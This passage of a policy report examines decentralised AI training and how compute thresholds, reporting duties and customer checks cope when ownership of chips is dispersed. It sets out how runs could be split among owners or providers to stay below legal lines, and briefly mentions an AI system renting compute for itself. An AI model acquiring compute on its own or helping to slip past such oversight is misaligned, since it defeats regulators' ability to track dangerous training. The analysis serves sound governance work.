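| Orion-100B (stopped early) | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | – |
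| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | – |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed pooled run by compute. It did slightly better than Llama 2 70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, and somewhat worse on several tests of common sense. The two models also differ in their data and training recipes, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much worse Covenant-72B is for having been trained over the internet. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in his AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might be a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

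Anyone could join the Covenant run if they brought at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but each round used contributions from an average of only 17. If each brought the minimum, about 135 chips were at work at a time. A program called a validator tested contributions on small samples of data, chose which to include, and marked down participants who seemed to have copied someone else's work. Contributors earned rewards through a blockchain.

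A training run can use a lot of compute and achieve little. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to what these projects have achieved. Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, has the most parameters in the table and by far the least training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a two-day test on 48 rented chips in five American data centres, which the company stopped because of the cost. During the test, a 100-billion-parameter model learned steadily while its 16 stages communicated over the internet, at about 65% of data-centre speed, but it was far from finished. DiLoCoX, which the company 0G advertises at 107 billion parameters, is likewise a training framework rather than a trained model.

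BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the blockchain network behind Covenant-72B would attempt to train a trillion-parameter model. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B. A model that used only some of its parameters for each token would need less.

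### What each extra site costs

DiLoCo gives somewhat worse results as the number of sites rises. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of several sizes, using one, two, four and eight copies and the same total data each time. With eight copies, the final loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the largest models did slightly better than with ordinary training.

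A 1% difference in loss sounds negligible. But loss falls so slowly as compute rises that making up the difference takes a lot of extra training. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in compute, and that a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. The second figure follows from the first if every eightfold increase in sites multiplies the penalty by 1.5:

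penalty = 1.5^(log M / log 8)

For M = 64 this gives 2.25, and for M = 10,000 about 6. A run of 10^25 FLOP across 10,000 sites would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a single cluster.

The formula also changes an earlier result. When 1,000 owners had 1,000 chips each, 33 of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Matching the quality of a centralised run of that size would take about 75 owners, because each new participant also adds to the penalty. Needing more than twice as many owners is a real obstacle, but it would not stop a group of determined companies.

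The exact numbers are unreliable because they extrapolate more than a thousandfold, from 8 sites to 10,000. Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight copies, or more than four with their largest model, which had 10 billion parameters. The penalty could turn out smaller, since it shrank as the models grew. Pipeline parallelism could also reduce it, because 10,000 machines arranged in 100 chains hold only 100 copies of the model, for which the formula gives a penalty of about 2.5.

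It could just as well be larger. In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained a small model across up to 64 sites. Each site did the same amount of work, so 64 sites used four times as much compute as 16. Yet when the sites had different kinds of text, the extra compute did not lower perplexity, which was 14.96 with 64 sites and 14.91 with 16.

Communication time adds to this penalty. INTELLECT-1's machines computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 8, so they spent 82% of the time computing. For Covenant-72B, a much bigger model, the figure was 94.5%, with 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange. The combined losses seem tolerable at this scale. Epoch AI found that INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as a conventional model from the same period with similar training compute.

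### Whether pooled runs can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet was probably feasible even at the scale of the largest models, and that the harder problem would be getting enough chips. The biggest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of models such as Grok 4. They had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs were growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in

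log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training will take five and a half years to catch up with the leading companies, reaching them in 2031. This estimate depends heavily on how fast those companies' training runs grow. If their runs stopped growing, 20-fold annual growth in decentralized training would close the gap in a little over two years.

To judge how long such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at the largest networks that volunteers or scattered investors have built. The earlier figure for Folding@home comes from its peak speed of 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, kept up for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds:

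2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and 44 times that of Covenant-72B. The same network would take about 16 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners have built equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre that draws a gigawatt of power and could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison is only of spending, because Bitcoin miners use chips that can do little else. It assumes people would invest as much in a shared model as they have in Bitcoin.

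From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in about 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. Growth would therefore have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests, which strengthens its main conclusion that pooled runs will not reach the frontier this decade.

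The record so far supports the same conclusion. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run grew eightfold in 15 months, or about 5-fold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. If pooled runs had grown 20-fold a year after Covenant-72B, one would have reached about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by now, but both of the later runs in the table are smaller than INTELLECT-1. A single big project could quickly change this.

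The developers are more hopeful, mainly because they expect to reach hardware that conventional training can't use. Cruz recalls a leading researcher describing decentralised pre-training as "like fighting gravity", but argues that taking part can be made cheaper. A participant in Covenant-72B needs equipment that rents for about $50 an hour, whereas Orion's method needs a single older chip at $1.25 an hour. Cruz also wants to use idle machines, as well as chips that cloud companies rent at discounts of up to 90% in exchange for the right to reclaim them at short notice.

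A project that is cheap to join doesn't necessarily train models more cheaply, though. Orion's 48 chips cost about $60 an hour and processed about 7,400 tokens a second for a 100-billion-parameter model, including pauses for synchronisation. By Lidin and colleagues' figures, one Covenant participant, at $50 an hour, processed about 9,300 tokens a second for a 72-billion-parameter model. Measured as tokens multiplied by parameters, the amount of training per dollar was roughly the same in both projects.

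The more important effect of low entry costs is that more people can take part. Pluralis-8B averaged about 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second over its 40 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would need a network about 170 times as powerful, or about 57,000 similar contributors. Folding@home had about five times as many graphics chips at its peak, so a network of that size is conceivable. But its volunteers were helping medical research, and it is unclear what would draw as many people to train a language model. Avraham and colleagues suggest offering ownership, since if no participant holds the whole model, nobody can take it for themselves and the contributors can share what it earns. No project has yet shown that such earnings would cover the cost of the chips.

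### Reinforcement learning over scattered machines

These forecasts are mostly about pre-training, which is the hardest stage to distribute. Reinforcement learning is much easier to distribute. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. A machine that generates attempts needs only a copy of the model, which can be two to five updates out of date, and it sends back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient. A copy of a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second.

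Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them, so about four-fifths of the work needed no fast connection. At that ratio, a reinforcement-learning run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days would need only about 640 of the earlier example's 3,200 chips in one cluster, and the other chips could be anywhere. The scattered work would probably take more chips than that remainder, because generating text uses chips less efficiently.

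Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* expects much of the compute in very large future runs to go to reinforcement learning and to generating artificial training data, which is also easy to divide. If so, a forecast based on pre-training underestimates what scattered owners could contribute. However, Prime Intellect chose a centralised setting for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, and INTELLECT-2 itself began with QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released. As long as companies publish strong models for anyone to download, owners who pool their chips can work on improving one of those and leave pre-training, the most communication-heavy stage, to someone with a data centre.

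## Compute thresholds and reporting duties under dispersed ownership

The argument that dispersed ownership would defeat compute thresholds and reporting duties has four premises:

1. Several owners can pool their compute for a dangerous training run.
2. No contributor crosses a legal line alone.
3. Nobody is clearly the developer of the resulting model.
4. The overseer learns of training runs only from parties that cross a line.

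If all four were true, a dangerous model could be created without anyone having to report it. The claim that nobody is clearly the developer is currently the weakest, because the main pooled runs so far have all had an organiser. The other three are partly true, depending on what a given law measures.

### Pooling a dangerous run

Covenant-72B, the largest completed pooled run, used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but a fixed threshold is easier to reach than a frontier that keeps advancing. If the largest pooled run keeps growing fivefold a year, as it did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, one will pass 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though, and pooled runs since Covenant-72B have been smaller.

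Europe also has a lower threshold, which pooled runs have already crossed. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B both exceed the threshold, but Consilience may be exempt because the guidelines exclude models that turn out not to be generally capable, and it did no better than guessing on MMLU. The duties are light, but they already raise the question of who should carry them out for a pooled model.

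A group that starts from a published model needs much less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that a small amount of reasoning training put OpenAI's o1 well ahead of GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions, while the same compute spent on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for it only after using more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification could use up to 10^25 FLOP without crossing that threshold. Both pooled groups and single companies could do a lot within that limit, so this gap has little to do with who owns the chips.

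### What each line measures

Whether a contributor crosses a line alone depends on whether the law measures a cluster, a model or a company's finances. Three cases show the difference:

- One firm owns a million chips at 20 sites, with 50,000 at each.
- A consortium of 33 companies, each with 1,000 chips, trains a model together under a named director.
- A network of 33,000 households, each with one chip, trains a model using software that needs no coordinator.

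The consortium and the network have the same number of chips. If pooling caused no losses, either could perform slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

| Line | One firm, 20 sites | Consortium of 33 companies | Network of 33,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations a second in one data centre | Each site has half of this | Each company has a hundredth of this | Each household has a hundred-thousandth of this |
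| 10^26 FLOP for one model | Applies to the firm | Applies, and the consortium or its director can answer for the model | The model exceeds the line, but nobody obvious can answer for it |
| $500 million in yearly revenue | Applies if the firm earns that much | Applies only if the consortium, together with any company that controls it, earns that much | There is no company to test |

The cluster threshold comes from President Biden's revoked executive order, and all three cases fall below it. The firm could perform ten times as many operations a second as the threshold without having to declare a single site, so a company can avoid this kind of threshold by scattering its sites, even if it owns them all. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but there is a limit to how far. At 10^18 operations a second, it would cover the consortium's members, along with many universities and small cloud companies.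 To cover the households, it would have to include anyone with one powerful chip.

A threshold for each model works much better, because dividing a training run among more owners doesn't change its total computing power. But the way the American laws identify the developer is still a problem. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power for it. Each company in the consortium uses only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a literal reading, the companies could produce a frontier model that has no frontier developer, unless the consortium itself counts as a person.

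The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". California's act does not define "person" in its own list of definitions, but a court might well read the word the same way. The federal FRONTIER Act applies to an "entity", which would cover a joint venture but perhaps not a loose network.

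Financial tests are the easiest for a group to fall below. Suppose each of the 33 companies earns $20 million a year. If New York treated them as one person, their combined revenue would be $660 million, well over its $500 million threshold. If they set up a joint venture that had no sales of its own and that none of them controlled, its revenue would be zero. The text is unclear about which figure the state would use. A spending test has a similar weakness, because a project that borrows volunteers' machines has little spending to count.

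A consortium below the revenue threshold would still have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, and to report serious incidents. It would be exempt from the duties that give the state earlier information, such as the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Enforcement would also be weaker, because New York's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. New York's earlier test, which defined large developers by compute, was better suited to groups. This year's amendment replaced it with a definition based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

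New York's act also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computing for universities in the state.

### Compute structuring and its model in banking law

A reporting threshold for each cluster or customer gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Compute structuring means splitting a training run into parts that each stay below the threshold. Seferis and Fist define it more broadly in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, as splitting or modifying AI workloads to avoid regulation.

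The idea comes from American banking law. Banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $27,000 in cash could make three deposits of $9,000 at three banks, and none of the banks would have to file that report. Each deposit is lawful in itself, but dividing the money to avoid the report is illegal, and the law calls it structuring. The legal definition covers people who act alone or with others, at one bank or several, on one day or many. The FFIEC, the council that coordinates American bank examiners, reproduces the definition in its manual.

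Banks must also have systems that can identify structuring, so detection doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, a ruling from the Treasury's financial crime unit, explains that a bank must file a report when transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the rules. That threshold is half the one for routine reports.

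A similar rule for compute would work best where a cloud company stands between the customer and the chips, as a bank does between a depositor and the financial system. Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible, given what cloud providers can realistically observe. Kryś and colleagues are less confident because a customer can use several providers, and they doubt that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving fast enough. Neither paper's solution helps much when people train on their own chips, because no cloud provider is involved.

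The banking rule against structuring also depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 a week because that is what the shop takes in has done nothing wrong. A large company that splits a training run between sites because electricity is short isn't structuring either. Neither are people who spread ownership so that no company or government can dominate them. Their holdings may fall below the reporting threshold for clusters, but they didn't divide them to avoid a report. A ban on structuring would therefore not cover most dispersed ownership. That is fair to the owners, but an overseer who wants to know about their joint training runs needs a rule that adds up the parts whatever the reason for dividing them.

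Developers could also deliberately avoid the cluster line. Rahman (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a determined developer could train models above every existing threshold on hardware below every proposed monitoring line. Rahman also concludes that the extra cost makes this unattractive for now, and that chip tracking, inspections and whistleblower programmes together could make such runs detectable again. Concentrated ownership would not prevent this kind of avoidance, because it involves a single developer spreading out its own hardware.

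### Counting linked holdings together

Laws usually deal with splitting by treating connected parties as one. California and New York count affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's revenue, and define an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this wording excludes a subsidiary that a company owns directly, but the omission is probably a drafting error.

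Such rules work well for a firm with many sites or a parent company with many subsidiaries. They do little about dispersed ownership, because its supporters want owners who don't control one another. New York's phrase about people acting in concert goes further, since it depends on what the parties do together rather than on who controls whom. The 33 companies would almost certainly count as acting in concert if they had signed an agreement to train a model, but it is harder to say whether 33,000 households would. A volunteer who installs a program and leaves it running may not know how large the model is or who else is taking part. Few people would volunteer if the state could hold each of them responsible for the whole model.

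Putting the duty on whoever coordinates the run is more practical, and the European Commission's guidelines take this approach. When a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then puts the model on the market, the provider (the party with the legal duties) is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority. Even so, a coordinator would be unwise to assume that it had no duties.

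Today's pooled runs have coordinators that are easy to find, such as Pluralis for Pluralis-8B and Macrocosmos for Orion-100B. Kryś and colleagues describe two ways such networks can be centralised. A single server may combine the updates, or an organisation may assign work to the machines and monitor them. Most networks are centralised in at least one of these ways, and either gives an overseer someone to contact.

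A coordinator can also comply with the European duty to give advance notice. Coordinators of open networks cannot know in advance who will contribute, but they choose the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate total training compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the estimate has to be accurate only to within 30%.

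This answer fails when there is no coordinator. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines would pass updates directly to one another, check one another's work and carry on when some dropped out. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network could have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". An authority could try to hold the people who wrote the software responsible, but they might have written it for general use and had no part in the run. It could also pursue whoever first published the finished model, but by then the model would be available to everyone and it would be too late for an early warning.

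Some duties lose their value before that point. New York requires large, privately held developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. If 33 companies owned equal shares of a joint venture, each would have about 3%, and the list would be empty. The state would know the venture's name and contact person but not who owned it.

On the other hand, dispersal can bring a training run under more authorities. New York's act covers models developed "in whole or in part" in the state, so a network with members in every state would arguably come under it, wherever its organisers lived. New York would still need someone to hold responsible for the run.

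### Learning about a run from other people

Overseers have some sources of information besides the developers who exceed a compute threshold. In Europe, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, even one below the threshold. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials there must review developers' reports but can ignore those from the public, and an incident report normally arrives after something has gone wrong. California also has a reporting channel for developers' employees, which would be of little use in a network of volunteers who have no employer.

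The number of owners in a pool affects how likely outsiders are to hear of it. Thirty-three companies can make a private agreement, but each is a substantial business with staff, contracts and perhaps its own regulator. A network of 33,000 households has to recruit strangers, and the open projects so far have done so in public, with websites, technical papers and running counts of participants. Smaller holdings make it less likely that any owner will cross a threshold alone, but they also mean that more people have to know about the run. An official may learn more about an open network from its recruitment page than about a company's internal project.

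That helps only if someone in government has the job of looking. None of these channels requires a contributor to tell anyone about a run before it starts, and a public recruitment page doesn't show what the model will be able to do.

### Whether frontier hardware stays too large to hide

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in late 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He considered them a reasonable way to identify the models that the four largest AI companies were about to train, but not a lasting basis for law. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. If lawmakers raise it, they miss smaller models that have caught up through better methods. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. He thought training across many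 sites would add to these problems, because developers could divide 10^26 operations in many ways and the government would find it harder to see how much compute they had used.

This objection is strong against thresholds set per facility or customer, but much weaker against the per-model thresholds in the European and state laws, because a model's total compute is the same however the developer divides it. Dispersal does make that total harder to verify, since an official who doubts a developer's figure can't check it by inspecting one building. Ball's points about cheaper compute and better methods still stand, but they would apply equally if one company owned every chip.

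Ball also listed several questions that were then open, including whether data centres with different owners could train a model together and whether different kinds of chips could take part. Researchers have since done both, though only at modest scale. He thought it unlikely that training would ever resemble Folding@home, and that still looks right for frontier models.

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller sees AI compute as "just distributed computing", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Mueller argues that nobody could regulate something so general without complete power over computing infrastructure everywhere. That would be a good reason not to regulate every use of a chip. But existing thresholds apply to a handful of very large training runs, and an overseer could find most of those without monitoring every computer.

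In 2025, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that fears about scattered training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data centre compute for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together, so a government could track their chip purchases. Each data centre would still be too big to keep secret. Many small ones would need large fibre-optic cables between them, and the construction would be easy to notice.

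The point about the number of companies has held up best, since a handful of them still own most of the world's AI compute and frontier models need more of it every year. Covenant-72B's training over the ordinary internet has weakened the point about cables, although the run was tiny by the standards of the leading companies.

The argument also concerns the frontier, which keeps advancing, while the legal thresholds are fixed. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, less than 0.1% of the compute that should exist by the end of this year. Tracking a dozen companies would find the most powerful models but could miss others above the legal threshold.

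Transformer argues that a company that scattered its machines would still be noticed. That argument depends on concentrated ownership, and it would fail if hundreds of independent parties owned the chips. How badly it would fail depends on how small the holdings were. With about 600 equal owners, each could still cross 10^26 FLOP alone and would be an identifiable developer. American bank supervisors already deal with thousands of banks, so an AI regulator could manage 600 owners. If the holdings were much smaller, the regulator would have to find the organiser of each pooled run instead.

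The article warned that reinforcement learning might weaken its argument, because the machines exchange data less often and could do without large facilities or new cables. INTELLECT-2 has since shown that reinforcement learning works with scattered contributors, but the training itself still took place in one cluster, run by a company that an overseer could identify.

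## Customer checks when there are many compute providers

Spreading compute among many owners affects know-your-customer checks more directly than it affects compute thresholds. A threshold applies to all the FLOP used to train a model, wherever the chips are, but a cloud provider can count only the FLOP it supplies.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a scheme of customer checks for the United States, based on those that banks make.

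### From identification to refusal

The duties would start at a set amount of compute. Egan and Heim suggest the amount behind the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that in 90 days takes about 6,400 of the chips in the earlier examples. When a customer is likely to pass the threshold, the provider would take these steps:

1. Identify the customer. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and checks them against government registries.
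2. Establish who stands behind it. The provider records the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It also asks what the compute is for and, where relevant, looks into anyone who will sublet it.
3. Watch for use above the threshold. The provider adds up the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80%.
4. Keep records of the large requests that it grants or refuses.
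5. Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile. The government defines the profile, which might include companies on a sanctions list, companies with unclear funding, and requests for far more compute than the leading models need.
6. Refuse or cut off service. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access, and the regulator can order a provider to stop serving a customer who breaks the rules.

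If a customer ran 6,400 chips steadily, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72. But the provider would usually know much sooner. An order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, so the customer has to negotiate with sales staff and reserve scarce chips in advance. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

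The government would not hear about every large run, since providers report only high-risk customers. A well-known American company could train a model above the threshold and appear only in its provider's records. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that the identity check could also stop an AI system from renting compute for itself, because a program isn't a legal entity.

### What a provider can see

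Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they already have most of the figures they need to estimate a customer's compute. Ninety days on 6,400 chips is about 13.8 million chip-hours, enough for 5 × 10^25 FLOP at top speed or 2 × 10^25 at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. The provider knows the upper limit from its bills but has to estimate utilization. It also can't tell from the total how much compute went into the final model. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times the compute of the final run, because it tries out different versions first. A customer who used 2 × 10^25 FLOP of rented compute might therefore have trained a model with only 5 × 10^24.

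The provider also knows which chips the customer ordered and how they are connected, which helps to distinguish training from running a finished model for users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds power draw and network traffic as signals, and reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that result had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who have one.

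These checks don't require access to the customer's code or data. Contracts usually forbid such access, and some cloud services encrypt the customer's work so that the provider can't read it. As a result, the provider has to rely on what the customer says the model is meant to do.

### Why a few large clouds suit the scheme

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the largest cloud businesses. A customer who wants thousands of connected chips will probably have to go to one of them or to one of a few specialist companies. Egan and Heim concluded that the scheme would affect only a small number of customers at a small number of providers. The providers they had in mind, which also included Nvidia and Oracle, could easily afford the staff to carry out the checks. Microsoft had itself called for such checks.

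A few large companies are also easier for a regulator to supervise. The regulator can learn how each one's billing system works, and a company with thousands of business customers has a lot to lose from a public penalty. If a large provider discovers that several accounts belong to the same customer, it can add up the accounts' use without asking anyone else. Egan and Heim think providers probably do this already to enforce their terms of service.

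Even so, a customer could evade the arrangement by using nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three clouds, staying below the threshold at all of them. But three companies can share information fairly easily, and a request for several thousand chips is unusual enough for each of them to remember.

### Hundreds of small rental firms

Suppose instead that 300 small firms rent out chips. Egan and Heim would apply the duties only to providers with enough chips to take a customer past the threshold. A firm with 1,000 chips would need about 19 months to supply one customer with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the scheme might not cover any of the 300. But seven such firms together could supply that much in 90 days.

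The obvious response is a lower threshold. If a customer divides a run among m providers, at least one of them must supply 1/m of the total or more. A threshold of T/m for each provider therefore guarantees that at least one of them will have to check a customer who uses T FLOP altogether:

| Providers | Threshold for each (FLOP) | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 × 10^24 | about 2,100 |
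| 30 | 6.7 × 10^23 | about 210 |
| 300 | 6.7 × 10^22 | about 21 |

With 300 providers, the threshold is barely higher than the compute for the 10-billion-parameter model that needs three ordinary servers. It would cover university groups and small start-ups that regulators have no reason to watch. Most checks would be on harmless customers, and there would no longer be a wide gap in compute use between ordinary customers and those regulators need to watch.

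The checks would also cost small firms more relative to their revenue. Suppose a compliance office costs $500,000 a year and a chip earns $2 an hour, all year round. A company with a million chips would earn $17.5 billion and spend about 0.003% of it on compliance. A firm with 1,000 chips would spend 2.9% of its $17.5 million in revenue, and a firm with 100 chips would spend 29%. These figures are illustrative, but any fixed cost pushes small firms to merge or leave the market. Strict checks could therefore undo some of the dispersal of ownership.

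Customer checks may be less effective when there are many providers, because a customer who is turned away can try another. If each provider independently has a 90% chance of spotting a false identity, the chance that all three large clouds refuse the customer is 0.9^3, or 73%. With 30 firms, the chance that all of them refuse falls to 4%. A firm that is short of business may also loosen its checks to avoid losing customers.

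However, a customer who needs chips from many firms at the same time faces more checks. If each firm has a 10% chance of noticing something wrong and the customer needs 30 firms, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. This figure is too high, because documents that deceive one firm will probably deceive others. Noticing also helps only if the firm reports its suspicion. A duty to report refusals therefore matters more when there are many providers than when there are three clouds, because a refused customer has many other firms to try.

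### Marketplaces that resell idle chips

Some owners rent out their chips for short periods through a marketplace that matches them with customers. The owner may know only the marketplace, and the marketplace's customer may be a reseller. The owner can then check the marketplace, and the marketplace can check the reseller, without anyone checking the developer who uses the chips.

Bank regulators recently faced a similar problem with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. The company that issues a token knows its first buyer, but the token may then pass to many other holders. According to *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026), American regulators proposed in June to limit issuers' checks to their direct customers, and provisionally rejected checks on every later holder as unfeasible.

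Compute should be easier to track than tokens, which can change hands without the issuer's help. A rented chip stays in its owner's building, and every hour of use goes through the owner's machine, so whoever arranges the rental can record it. A marketplace with a thousand small owners can also add up what one customer rents from all of them, which none of the owners could do alone. Placing the duty to check customers on the marketplace would therefore restore much of the oversight lost when ownership spreads, without each owner needing a compliance office.

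Customer checks through a marketplace would work less well if there were several marketplaces, because each customer's total would be split again, or if resellers didn't pass on their customers' names. A marketplace might also be software that no company operates, which would leave the regulator with nobody to supervise. A company that runs a marketplace could argue that it only introduces buyers to sellers, so a law would have to define "provider" broadly enough to include it.

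### Owners who use only their own machines

A developer that trains on its own chips has no provider to check it. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI can already train on chips that their parent companies own. By Epoch AI's estimates, these three used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025. Roughly half of the leading laboratories' compute could therefore fall outside a scheme limited to rented chips, even though ownership is concentrated.

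Egan and Heim saw this gap and suggest treating large companies that use their own compute as providers too, so that they would have to monitor themselves and keep records. That would probably need a new presidential order. It would also be a different kind of check, because the company under scrutiny would supply the information itself, and nobody would have a separate bill to compare with its account.

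A regulator could at least demand records from a company with 300,000 chips and visit its site, but it could hardly do the same for tens of thousands of households with one chip each. Customer checks do not help there, and the regulator would need other means, such as tracking the chips themselves.

### The cost of checks in banking

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and their experience suggests that such checks could be expensive for compute providers. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US government's 2024 budget gave FinCEN, the agency that enforces the rules, $229 million. By these figures, which Egan and Heim cite, US institutions spend nearly 180 times as much as the agency, so private firms bear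 nearly all the cost of the system.

The comparison overstates what a compute scheme would cost. The banking figure covers all work against financial crime, including monitoring vast numbers of payments, whereas a compute scheme with a high threshold might involve a few dozen customers. But with hundreds of providers and a low threshold, compute checks would be much more like those in banking.

The benefits of this spending are harder to measure. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. In 1985 they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply, but customers also tried harder to avoid reports. This shows that penalties can make firms file reports, but neither this episode nor the spending figures show how much crime the reports prevented. A compute regulator that judged its scheme by the number of reports could overestimate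 how much harm it prevented, especially if small firms reported every customer as a precaution.

### Adding up a customer's use across providers

The most direct remedy for customers splitting their computing among providers is a shared register of large customers. Each provider would enter its large customers and how much computing power they use, and the register would total each customer's use across providers. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and the internet addresses a cluster communicates with might reveal a training run divided among cloud providers, but that this will be difficult unless the providers share information.

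Competition law is an obstacle to sharing customer information among providers, because a register of who buys how much compute would help rivals sell to those customers. If the largest clouds ran the register, they could see which customers of small firms were growing and try to win them over, which would make the market more concentrated. Egan and Heim cite a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Warnings about suspicious customers are quite similar to cyber threat information, but routine figures for every large customer are closer to ordinary sales data, and providers would probably want a law to protect them before sharing those figures.

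Egan and Heim also suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Two companies compare their customer lists in scrambled form and learn only which names appear on both. This protects the other customers, but it doesn't by itself add up how much the shared ones used. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from three pairs among three providers to

300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850

pairs among 300. A central service could avoid this, but someone would have to run it.

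The government could run the register itself, so that no provider saw another's figures. Officials would then have a list of everyone who rents a lot of compute, which foreign spies would want to steal and a government could use against its critics. A lower threshold would make the list longer and more intrusive.

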